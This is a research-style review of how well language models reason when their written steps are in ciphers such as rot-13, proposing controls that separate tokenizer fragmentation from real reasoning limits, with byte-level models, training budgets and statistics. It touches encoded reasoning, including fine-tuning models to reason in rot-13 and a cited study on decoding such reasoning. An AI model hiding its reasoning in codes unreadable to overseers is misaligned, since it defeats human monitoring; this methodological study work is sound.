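*The Constraint Tax* (2026) expresses a similar idea for strict output formats as Q = f(R_reason, R_format, B_decode). Answer quality, Q, depends on the resources for reasoning, the resources for formatting, and the number of tokens the model may write. The same format should take up a larger share of a small model's resources than of a large one's. The equation doesn't specify f, so it summarizes the hypothesis without giving a numerical prediction.

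Most of the evidence comes from formats such as JSON, a standard layout for data with named fields, quotation marks and brackets. Nearly all the words in these formats keep their usual spelling and tokens, so if a model still solves fewer problems, fragmentation is unlikely to be the reason.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and three other formats. Across six open models and three reasoning benchmarks, 76 of 144 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in 72 of those the required format lowered accuracy. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking every token that would break the format lowered it by a further 1.6 points. Most of the loss therefore occurred while the models could still produce any token. Letting a model reason freely first and format its answer afterwards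 recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Simply asking for a format barely reduced the performance of three of the four commercial models in the study, including Claude Haiku 4.5. If formatting does compete with reasoning, the effect must be small for those models on those problems.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that asking for JSON lowers accuracy only when a problem is near the limit of a model's ability. On easy school-level problems, it changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Fan then used 100 competition problems and added a control prompt that asked for the same detailed working as the JSON prompt, but in ordinary prose.

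| Model | Free working | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions account for only part of the losses. Much of Haiku's drop occurred because its longer JSON answers ran into the token limit. GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence for competition. When Fan quadrupled the limit and no answers were cut off, its accuracy was still 28 points lower with JSON than with free working. In a separate run, it scored 37.4% when it had to reason in JSON, 56.7% when it reasoned freely before converting its solution to JSON, and 59.6% with no JSON.

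This is good evidence that writing in a demanding format can interfere with solving a problem, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. Fan doesn't measure spare capacity directly, and a model's ordinary score doesn't reliably indicate it, since Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same with free working. The format might also lower a model's score by forcing its solution into an unhelpful order, without using up any computation. Fan also cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so the effect is far from universal.

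Writing in a cipher could compete with reasoning about the problem either more or less than writing in JSON does. A cipher changes the spelling of every word, not just the layout, which should take more work. But it also gives the model more forward passes, some of which might have spare capacity for the problem.

### Telling competition from fragmentation

Models succeed when they reason first and convert later, but this doesn't distinguish the two explanations. A model that reasons in English avoids both competition while it solves the problem and the need to write and reread unusual fragments, so its accuracy should recover under either explanation.

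The pattern of misspellings would be more informative. Suppose a model has to write the same ciphered words while solving an easy problem and a hard one. If the only obstacle is that it spells badly in those fragments, it should misspell the words about equally often in both. If spelling and solving interfere with each other, it should misspell them more often on the hard problem, or spell accurately but make more mathematical mistakes.

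Researchers could also have a model reason in a token-level cipher made of common tokens, so that it would still have to convert each word but without splitting words into fragments. A large recovery in accuracy would suggest that fragmentation had caused the loss, and a small one would suggest competition or lack of practice with the code. The result would be clearer if the model had been trained on both kinds of code until it could translate into each equally well.

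Both explanations can be true, because spelling a word in unfamiliar fragments may use capacity that the model needs to solve the problem. If so, switching to whole tokens should help most on problems near the limit of the model's ability and make little difference on easy ones.

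## How can an experiment separate a tokenizer effect from a limit on reasoning?

A researcher can separate the two by varying the cipher or encoding independently of how the text is split into tokens, and by testing reading, writing and reasoning separately. No single control rules out every other explanation, so a limit on reasoning becomes the likely cause only if performance still drops after the researcher removes the other causes. Models that read single letters or bytes also avoid fragmentation, but no one appears to have published a test of such a model reasoning in ciphered text.

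### A control for each explanation

| Possible cause of a lower score | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Split plain text into unusual tokens, or use a cipher that swaps whole tokens | Re-split words are still words the model knows, and swapped tokens keep their old meanings |
| Length | Compare texts with the same number of tokens | The tokens can still differ in rarity and in where they cut a word |
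| Changed computation | Add filler tokens to a plain problem | Filler needs no decoding, so it may help where fragments would not |
| Unfamiliar code | Compare a common cipher with a rare one, or train the model on the rare one | Training gives practice with the cipher's fragments as well as its rule |
| Training or output budget | Match the training in two ways, and raise the output limit until few answers reach it | A model that repeats itself will fill any limit |
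| Competition between spelling and solving | Count misspellings on easy and hard problems | Hard problems may also need rarer words |
| A real limit on reasoning | Remove all the causes above and see whether the loss remains | There may be a cause that nobody has tested |

Anyone can check output limits and count misspellings, because both checks need only the model's answers. Re-splitting the text into different tokens, however, is usually possible only with open models.

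### Crossing the code with the split

Each control changes one thing at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only in combination. A crossed design can detect these effects because it tests every code with every split.

| Code | Usual split | Split further, to equal length | Whole tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | The baseline | Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces | Same as the baseline |
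| Common cipher | Rot-13 | Rot-13 with a few extra splits | A token swap that the model has practised |
| Rare cipher | A newly scrambled alphabet | The same text with a few extra splits | A token swap that the model has never seen |

To match lengths, the researcher picks a target at least as long as the longest text and splits tokens in the other texts until they reach it. Wolf and colleagues use "depth" for the number of tokens that a split adds. If a text takes 100 tokens in plain English, 240 in rot-13 and 250 in the scrambled alphabet, the plain version needs a depth of 150 and the rot-13 version a depth of 10. Even when split into single characters, plain English has only about four times its usual number of tokens, so it cannot match the length of Morse code, which takes nearly seven times as many tokens as plain English.

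Rot-13 is more common than a scrambled alphabet and also has a simpler rule. To isolate the effect of practice, a researcher could scramble two alphabets at random, train one copy of a model on the first and another copy on the second, and test both copies on both. Each alphabet would then be familiar to one copy and unfamiliar to the other. The same method could give a model practice with a token swap, which it wouldn't otherwise get.

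The researcher then runs the whole grid three times to test reading, writing and reasoning separately. The writing test gives the model a finished English solution to encipher, so a failure to solve the problem can't lower its writing score.

In the reading test, the researcher can split the question into the desired tokens directly. In the other two tests, the model generates its own tokens, so the researcher has to block unwanted tokens or train the model on examples with the desired split. Blocking tokens can itself lower accuracy, so it should also be done in the plain-English condition. Training examples should split each word in one fixed way, because random splits in the text a model learns to predict raise the lowest loss it can reach.

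If a model can't reason in a cipher when instructed to, fine-tuning can teach it to, as it did for rot-13 in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model takes the reasoning test and gets these scores, all of which are invented.

| Language of the written steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain English, usual split | 80% |
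| Plain English, re-split to the ciphers' length | 74% |
| Common cipher | 70% |
| Rare cipher with the same number of tokens | 40% |

The drop from 80% to 74% is the combined effect of unusual fragments, extra length and changed computation when the words themselves are familiar. To break this drop down further, the researcher could add a split that moves the token boundaries but adds almost no tokens.

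The drop from 74% to 70% occurs when the length stays the same but the fragments no longer spell English words. These 4 points are the net loss from working in a well-practised code. The loss from converting letters could be larger but partly offset, because practice may have made rot-13's fragments easier for the model than oddly split English.

The number of tokens can't explain the 30-point gap between the two ciphers. The most likely cause is lack of practice with the less common cipher, if both ciphers replace each letter with one fixed letter. The model scores 70% in the common cipher, so the drop isn't evidence that it needs ordinary language to reason.

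That last step assumes the model needs its written steps. Suppose it gets 35% when it must answer immediately. Written reasoning then adds 45 points in English, 35 in rot-13 and only 5 in the rare cipher. If it got 68% when answering immediately, its 70% score with rot-13 would show almost nothing about its reasoning in that cipher.

The three drops add up to 40 points because each one starts where the last one ended, so fragmentation and length may not account for exactly 6 of the 40 points lost in the rare cipher. Suppose the model scores 62% with an equally unfamiliar token swap, which keeps words whole. Fragmentation and length would then lower the score by about 22 points in an unfamiliar code, from 62% to 40%, but by only 6 in plain English. The difference of 16 points is an interaction, meaning that one obstacle does more harm when another is present. A plausible reason is that a model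 can rebuild a familiar English word from its pieces, but in a rare cipher it has to work out which letters each piece contains and then convert them. The 22 points could be too low, because the old meanings of the swapped tokens may have misled the model and lowered its score on the swap.

Equal changes in the odds of a right answer can also look unequal in percentage points. A fall from 80% to 74% cuts the odds from 4 to 1 to about 2.85 to 1, which multiplies them by 0.71. Reversing that change from a score of 40% would raise the score to 48%, a gain of 8 points instead of 6.

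The other two tests help explain the 40%. If the model also misspells a third of the words when it enciphers a finished solution, poor spelling may be enough to explain the loss. If it enciphers nearly every word correctly, the researcher could train it further on the rare cipher and give it harder and easier problems. A rise to 70% with practice would rule out a lasting limit. If the score stays near 40% despite accurate spelling, enough room and a whole-token version of the code, that is the result we would expect from a real limit on reasoning.

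### Training and output budgets

Researchers who compare training on a cipher with training on English have to decide whether to keep the number of tokens or the number of problems equal. Suppose an English solution takes 1,000 tokens and training is limited to one million tokens. The model then sees 1,000 solved problems in English, but only 403 in a cipher with a token inflation of 2.48. Training on 1,000 problems in the cipher would take 2.48 million tokens and about 2.48 times as much computation as in English.

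Training on equal numbers of tokens and training on equal numbers of problems can each bias the comparison, so the safest course is to run both. If performance on the cipher lags with equal tokens but catches up with equal problems, the training budget caused the gap. If it lags in both cases, too few solved problems can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers who compare tokenizers must also choose between training each model on the same number of tokens and training each on the same text. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, each on about 100 billion tokens. That was about 100 gigabytes of text for the model that reads single bytes and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. They chose equal tokens because equal text would have given some models many more training steps than others. As a check, they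 trained four of the models on the same text. The models' average loss of accuracy on altered questions was 24% either way, even though training on the same text gave one model 70% more tokens than another. This suggests that the choice matters little for tests of typos and odd formatting, but the study didn't train any model on a cipher.

Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained a byte-level model and a token-based one on the same ten billion bytes in the same order. They matched bytes rather than tokens because, with equal token counts, the model whose tokenizer compresses better trains on more text.

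Output limits also need adjusting. A simple method is to multiply the English limit by the cipher's token inflation, which raises 2,048 tokens to about 5,100. Even that may be too little, because models can use many tokens on spelling alone. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend on individual characters, DeepSeek-R1 used more than 12,000 tokens trying to break up one simple row of a game board.

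The clearest sign of a tight token limit is a cluster of failures with the same length. In *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, 178 of the 193 failures in one run came to exactly 4,096 tokens, and the model hadn't finished its reasoning in any of the 193. Three more failures came to 4,095 tokens and three to 4,097, because the researchers counted tokens by running the tokenizer on the output again, which can place token boundaries differently. A check for cut-off answers should therefore allow for a difference of a token or so. In another of the study's runs, two failures stopped well short of the limit, and both ended in a repeating loop. A higher limit wouldn't help a model stuck in a loop, so researchers should also search long answers for repetition.

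### Floor effects, small samples and weak models

A model can often solve some problems in a reasoning test without written steps, which sets a floor above zero. In the invented example, that floor is 35%, so a rare cipher can hardly push the model's score below it. If a second rare cipher were much harder than the first, the model might still score 36% or 37% with it, and the two ciphers would look almost equally difficult. Researchers can avoid this by choosing problems that a model rarely solves without written steps but usually solves with written steps in English.

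A small sample can hide a difference or create one. Fang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which suits experiments that give a model the same problems under two conditions. It ignores problems with the same outcome in both and compares the rest:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of problems the model solves only in the first condition, and c is the number it solves only in the second. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and solves 10 only with the usual split and 4 only with the unusual one. Its score falls by 6 points, but the result is 2.6, so the drop could easily be chance. With 400 problems and the same proportions, the result is 10.3, which is significant.

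Splitting a few problems in many different ways doesn't make up for having so few. Wolf and colleagues took 16 sentences, split tokens in each at random up to 20 times, and measured how much harder it became for OLMo-2-7B to predict the text that should follow. The sentence accounted for 43% of the variation in that measure, the number of splits for 36%, and the choice of tokens to split for only 21%. As splits accumulated, the effect of each further split grew in nine sentences, shrank in four and showed no clear trend in three. A researcher therefore can't estimate the effect of 150 splits by multiplying the effect of ten by fifteen.

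Testing a range of models is more informative than testing one weak model. In *SubTokenTest*, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did worse on most tasks than the model it was built from, apparently because its long reasoning added errors. Larger reasoning models had less of this problem, so testing only the small one could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that written reasoning hurts performance on such tasks.

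Models may also differ more in letter ciphers than in token swaps. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that very different models lose accuracy at nearly the same rate when whole words are missing from a text, but at different rates when letters are wrong. They attribute this to the tokenizer, because one wrong letter changes how it splits the surrounding word. If ciphers have the same effect, results from one model will be the least reliable guide to other models when the cipher works on letters.

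### When a control makes no difference

Suppose a researcher puts a space after every letter of a ciphered text to make each letter its own token, and the score doesn't change. Fragmentation may still have lowered the original score. The spaces may have failed to produce the intended tokens, or they may have caused harm of their own that cancelled the benefit.

Altıntaş and colleagues' models lost 64% of their accuracy on average when the letters of simple English questions were separated by spaces, and 67% when they were separated by hyphens. The byte-level model lost 69% with spaces and 67% with hyphens. Its tokens are single bytes with or without the extra characters, so its loss can't come from a different split of the words. The models had about a billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, and stronger models may cope better. Even so, inserting spaces can lower accuracy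 for reasons other than tokenization, so it doesn't isolate a tokenizer effect.

A second obstacle can also hide the benefit, as unfamiliar symbols may have done for GPT-4o-mini. Researchers therefore have to remove each obstacle separately and then both together, which is another reason to use a crossed design.

When a control doesn't change a model's performance, the result is informative only if the researcher has shown that the control works elsewhere. One way is to apply it to the same model on a task where the way text is split into tokens is known to matter. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, counts letters better when it receives them as single characters. If a method of separating letters improves its counting but not its reasoning in a cipher, the method evidently gives the model usable letters, and fragmentation becomes a less likely cause of the failure. The published results of checks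 on disguised puzzles and programs include no such demonstration, which is one reason they leave the question open.

The researcher should also report how large an effect the test could have missed. With 100 problems, a result of "no significant difference" is compatible with a loss of several points.

### Networks that read single letters

If each letter is always one token, a letter substitution can't split words into more tokens. Shen and Smith (2025) trained ALICE, a transformer that uses one token per letter, to solve cryptograms. The solver has to recover a sentence without knowing which of 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible alphabets was used to encipher it. ALICE has 85 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model.

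Shen and Smith varied the number of different alphabets in training but kept the number of examples the same. With 1,000 alphabets, the network didn't reliably solve ciphers it had never seen. With 1,500, it solved them almost perfectly, so it must have learned a general method instead of memorizing particular ciphers. After longer training, the main version got 1.09% of characters wrong in texts shorter than 128 characters and 0.06% in longer ones. These rates include spaces and punctuation, which the cipher leaves unchanged, so the error rate for letters alone is somewhat higher.

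The researchers also decoded the network's internal state at each layer. The early layers mostly got the letter frequencies right, and whole words appeared in the later ones.

A transformer that receives single letters can therefore learn to handle an unfamiliar alphabet with enough training, even when the meaning of each letter changes from text to text. Shen and Smith tried giving the network new letter embeddings for every text, and it did no better than with fixed ones. This contradicts an assumption behind *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Models Crack Substitution Ciphers?* (2020), which converted the letters into a form based on their frequency before training a character-level transformer on ciphers in 14 languages.

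We can learn little from ALICE about why language models fail, though. Its design includes part of the solution, because it averages its internal states over every occurrence of a symbol and so always decodes that symbol the same way. It also only deciphers text, and Shen and Smith gave it no reasoning problems.

Shen and Smith compare ALICE with ChatGPT running GPT-5, which failed twice on a cryptogram of "Simplicity saves strength". One of its answers was "Understand your limits", which has the wrong number of letters. ALICE got two letters wrong. Shen and Smith suggest that ChatGPT's tokens could partly explain its failure, but they ran no control for this. The puzzle was also unusually hard because, by their account, a text of fewer than about 30 characters doesn't contain enough information to have a single solution, and this one had 25.

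### Byte-level language models

A byte-level language model reads and writes text as bytes, with no fixed vocabulary of word parts. An English letter and its rot-13 replacement are each one byte, so the cipher doesn't lengthen the text. But processing every byte separately takes a lot of compute, so many of these models group bytes into patches before passing them to the main network. The grouping method determines whether a cipher can still fragment words.

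| Type of model | How it groups bytes | What rot-13 would change |
|---|---|---|
| The byte-level model in *TokSuite* | It doesn't group them | Neither the number nor the position of the units |
| Maliyawala and Lisal's model | Every four bytes | Neither the number nor the position of the units |
| Byte Latent Transformer | It starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict | Probably more patches |
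| Bolmo | It copies the splits of a standard tokenizer | Probably the same fragmentation as in a token-based model |

The last two rows are inferences from how the models work. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) uses a small helper model to estimate how uncertain the next byte is, and starts a new patch when the uncertainty passes a threshold. In the paper's example, the first letter of the answer to "Who composed the Magic Flute?" is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy. In rot-13, the name is "Zbmneg". A helper model that had rarely seen rot-13 would be uncertain about nearly every letter, so it would split the name into several patches. The main network runs once per patch, so it would also do more computation on the ciphered text.

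In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, a token-based model with 7 billion parameters, into a byte-level one. They trained the part that sets patch boundaries to match the original tokenizer's boundaries, and it soon did so with over 99% accuracy. At every byte, Bolmo also adds the embedding of the longest token from the original vocabulary that ends there. In a ciphered word, it would add the embeddings of word parts that match only by chance. Bolmo does much better than Olmo 3 on character-level tasks, but it would be a poor choice for a test meant to remove the tokenizer's influence.

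Even a suitable byte-level model differs from a token-based one in other ways. It is trained to spell out every word, and it spreads its computation differently over the text. Either difference could explain better reasoning in rot-13. The fairest comparison would train one model of each kind on the same data with about the same computation, then measure how much each one's performance drops from plain to ciphered text. If both drop by the same amount, fragmentation by the cipher is unlikely to be the main cause.

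Maliyawala and Lisal's pair of models comes close to this standard. Each model has about 350 million parameters, and their training computation differs by about 2%. After equal fine-tuning, the byte-level model scored higher on a test of character manipulation (53.7% to 40.0%), and the token-based model scored higher on a test of factual recall (16.5% to 7.0%). Because the two models start from different scores in plain English, a researcher should compare how much each model's score drops from plain English to the cipher, not just their scores in the cipher.

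Their experiment also showed that passage length can distort the comparison, a problem that a cipher would make worse. The token-based model had trained on passages of 512 tokens, which hold about 1,760 bytes of ordinary text. It predicted computer code worse than the byte-level model did when tested on stretches of 2,048 bytes, but better when the stretches fitted its training length. If a cipher reduced tokens to two characters each, 512 tokens would hold only about 1,000 bytes, so the token-based model would exceed its training length on much shorter passages.

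Comparisons should also use accuracy, because measures of how well a model predicts text depend on the tokenizer. The usual measure is bits per byte, where lower is better. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show the problem with untrained models that give every token the same probability. For such a model,

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂(vocabulary size)

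An untrained model that guesses uniformly among the about 200,000 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer has a loss of 17.6 bits per token. Zychlinski and Kainan measured 4.8 characters per token for a plain passage and 2.1 for the same passage in a Caesar cipher, so the model's loss would be 3.7 bits per byte on the plain passage and 8.4 on the enciphered one. An untrained byte-level model has a loss of 8 bits per byte on both. The cipher would thus seem to hurt only the token-based model, although neither model has learned anything.

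Bits per byte is also a weak predictor of ability in trained models. Across models with 85 different tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found a correlation of −0.30 between bits per byte and accuracy on school-level mathematics problems.

### The nearest tests to a cipher

There is good evidence that byte-level models cope better with misspellings. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), every byte-level model was more robust to altered text than a token-based model trained with the same data and computation. In Altıntaş and colleagues' study, English spelling and grammar errors lowered the byte-level model's accuracy by 4%, compared with an average of 11% across all 14 models.

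But a typo leaves most of a word intact, whereas a cipher replaces every letter. The closest test in *TokSuite* used letters in unusual forms, such as circled or double-struck letters. The byte-level model lost 58% of its accuracy on these, close to the average loss of 59%. With upside-down letters it lost 73%, compared with an average of 60%. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, which turns most styled letters back into ordinary ones before splitting the text, lost only 9% on the styled letters. The questions were therefore easy enough, and the unfamiliar symbols caused the other models' losses.

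This suggests that a byte-level model can still fail when every symbol is unfamiliar. It is only indirect evidence about ciphers, because many of these symbols take two to four bytes each, which made the text longer for the byte-level model too. Rot-13 would not lengthen the text in bytes. The questions also asked for simple facts, such as the capital of France, and required no written reasoning.

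No published study appears to have tested whether a byte-level model can reason in ciphered text. One difficulty is that the models best suited to the test are small. A model with 350 million or a billion parameters may solve too few reasoning problems in plain English for any drop caused by the cipher to be detectable.

### Training with varied splits

Another approach keeps the tokenizer but trains the model on varied splits. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) randomly replaces some tokens with pairs of smaller ones. A model with 50 million parameters trained this way to add numbers became nearly perfect, even on questions split in three ways it hadn't seen in training. A model trained only on single characters scored close to zero with any other split.

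The method also works on models that have already been trained. After 30,000 training steps with ordinary tokens, one model needed only 2,000 more with varied tokens before it could learn to solve puzzles about the letters in words almost perfectly.

Examples in a prompt can have a smaller effect without training. Steger and colleagues gave Llama-8B ten solved letter puzzles before a re-split question. Its accuracy was 72.3% when the examples had their usual tokens and up to 80.7% when they had varied ones. On general multiple-choice questions, the gains were mostly small. A cipher experiment should therefore use prompt examples with the same kind of split in every condition, because the examples could otherwise create a difference themselves.

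A model trained on text split into tokens in varied ways would help test the fragmentation explanation. If it performs as well on re-split English as on normally split English but still fails in a cipher of the same length, trouble with unfamiliar pieces of known words can't explain the failure. Success in the cipher would be harder to interpret, because the training also teaches the model which letters its tokens contain, which helps with decoding.

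Neither of these studies reports a test on ciphered text. A direct test would train one copy of a model with varied splits and another with the usual ones. Both copies would then learn to reason in the same rare cipher from the same solved problems. If fragmentation is the main obstacle, the first copy should need fewer problems to reach a given score.
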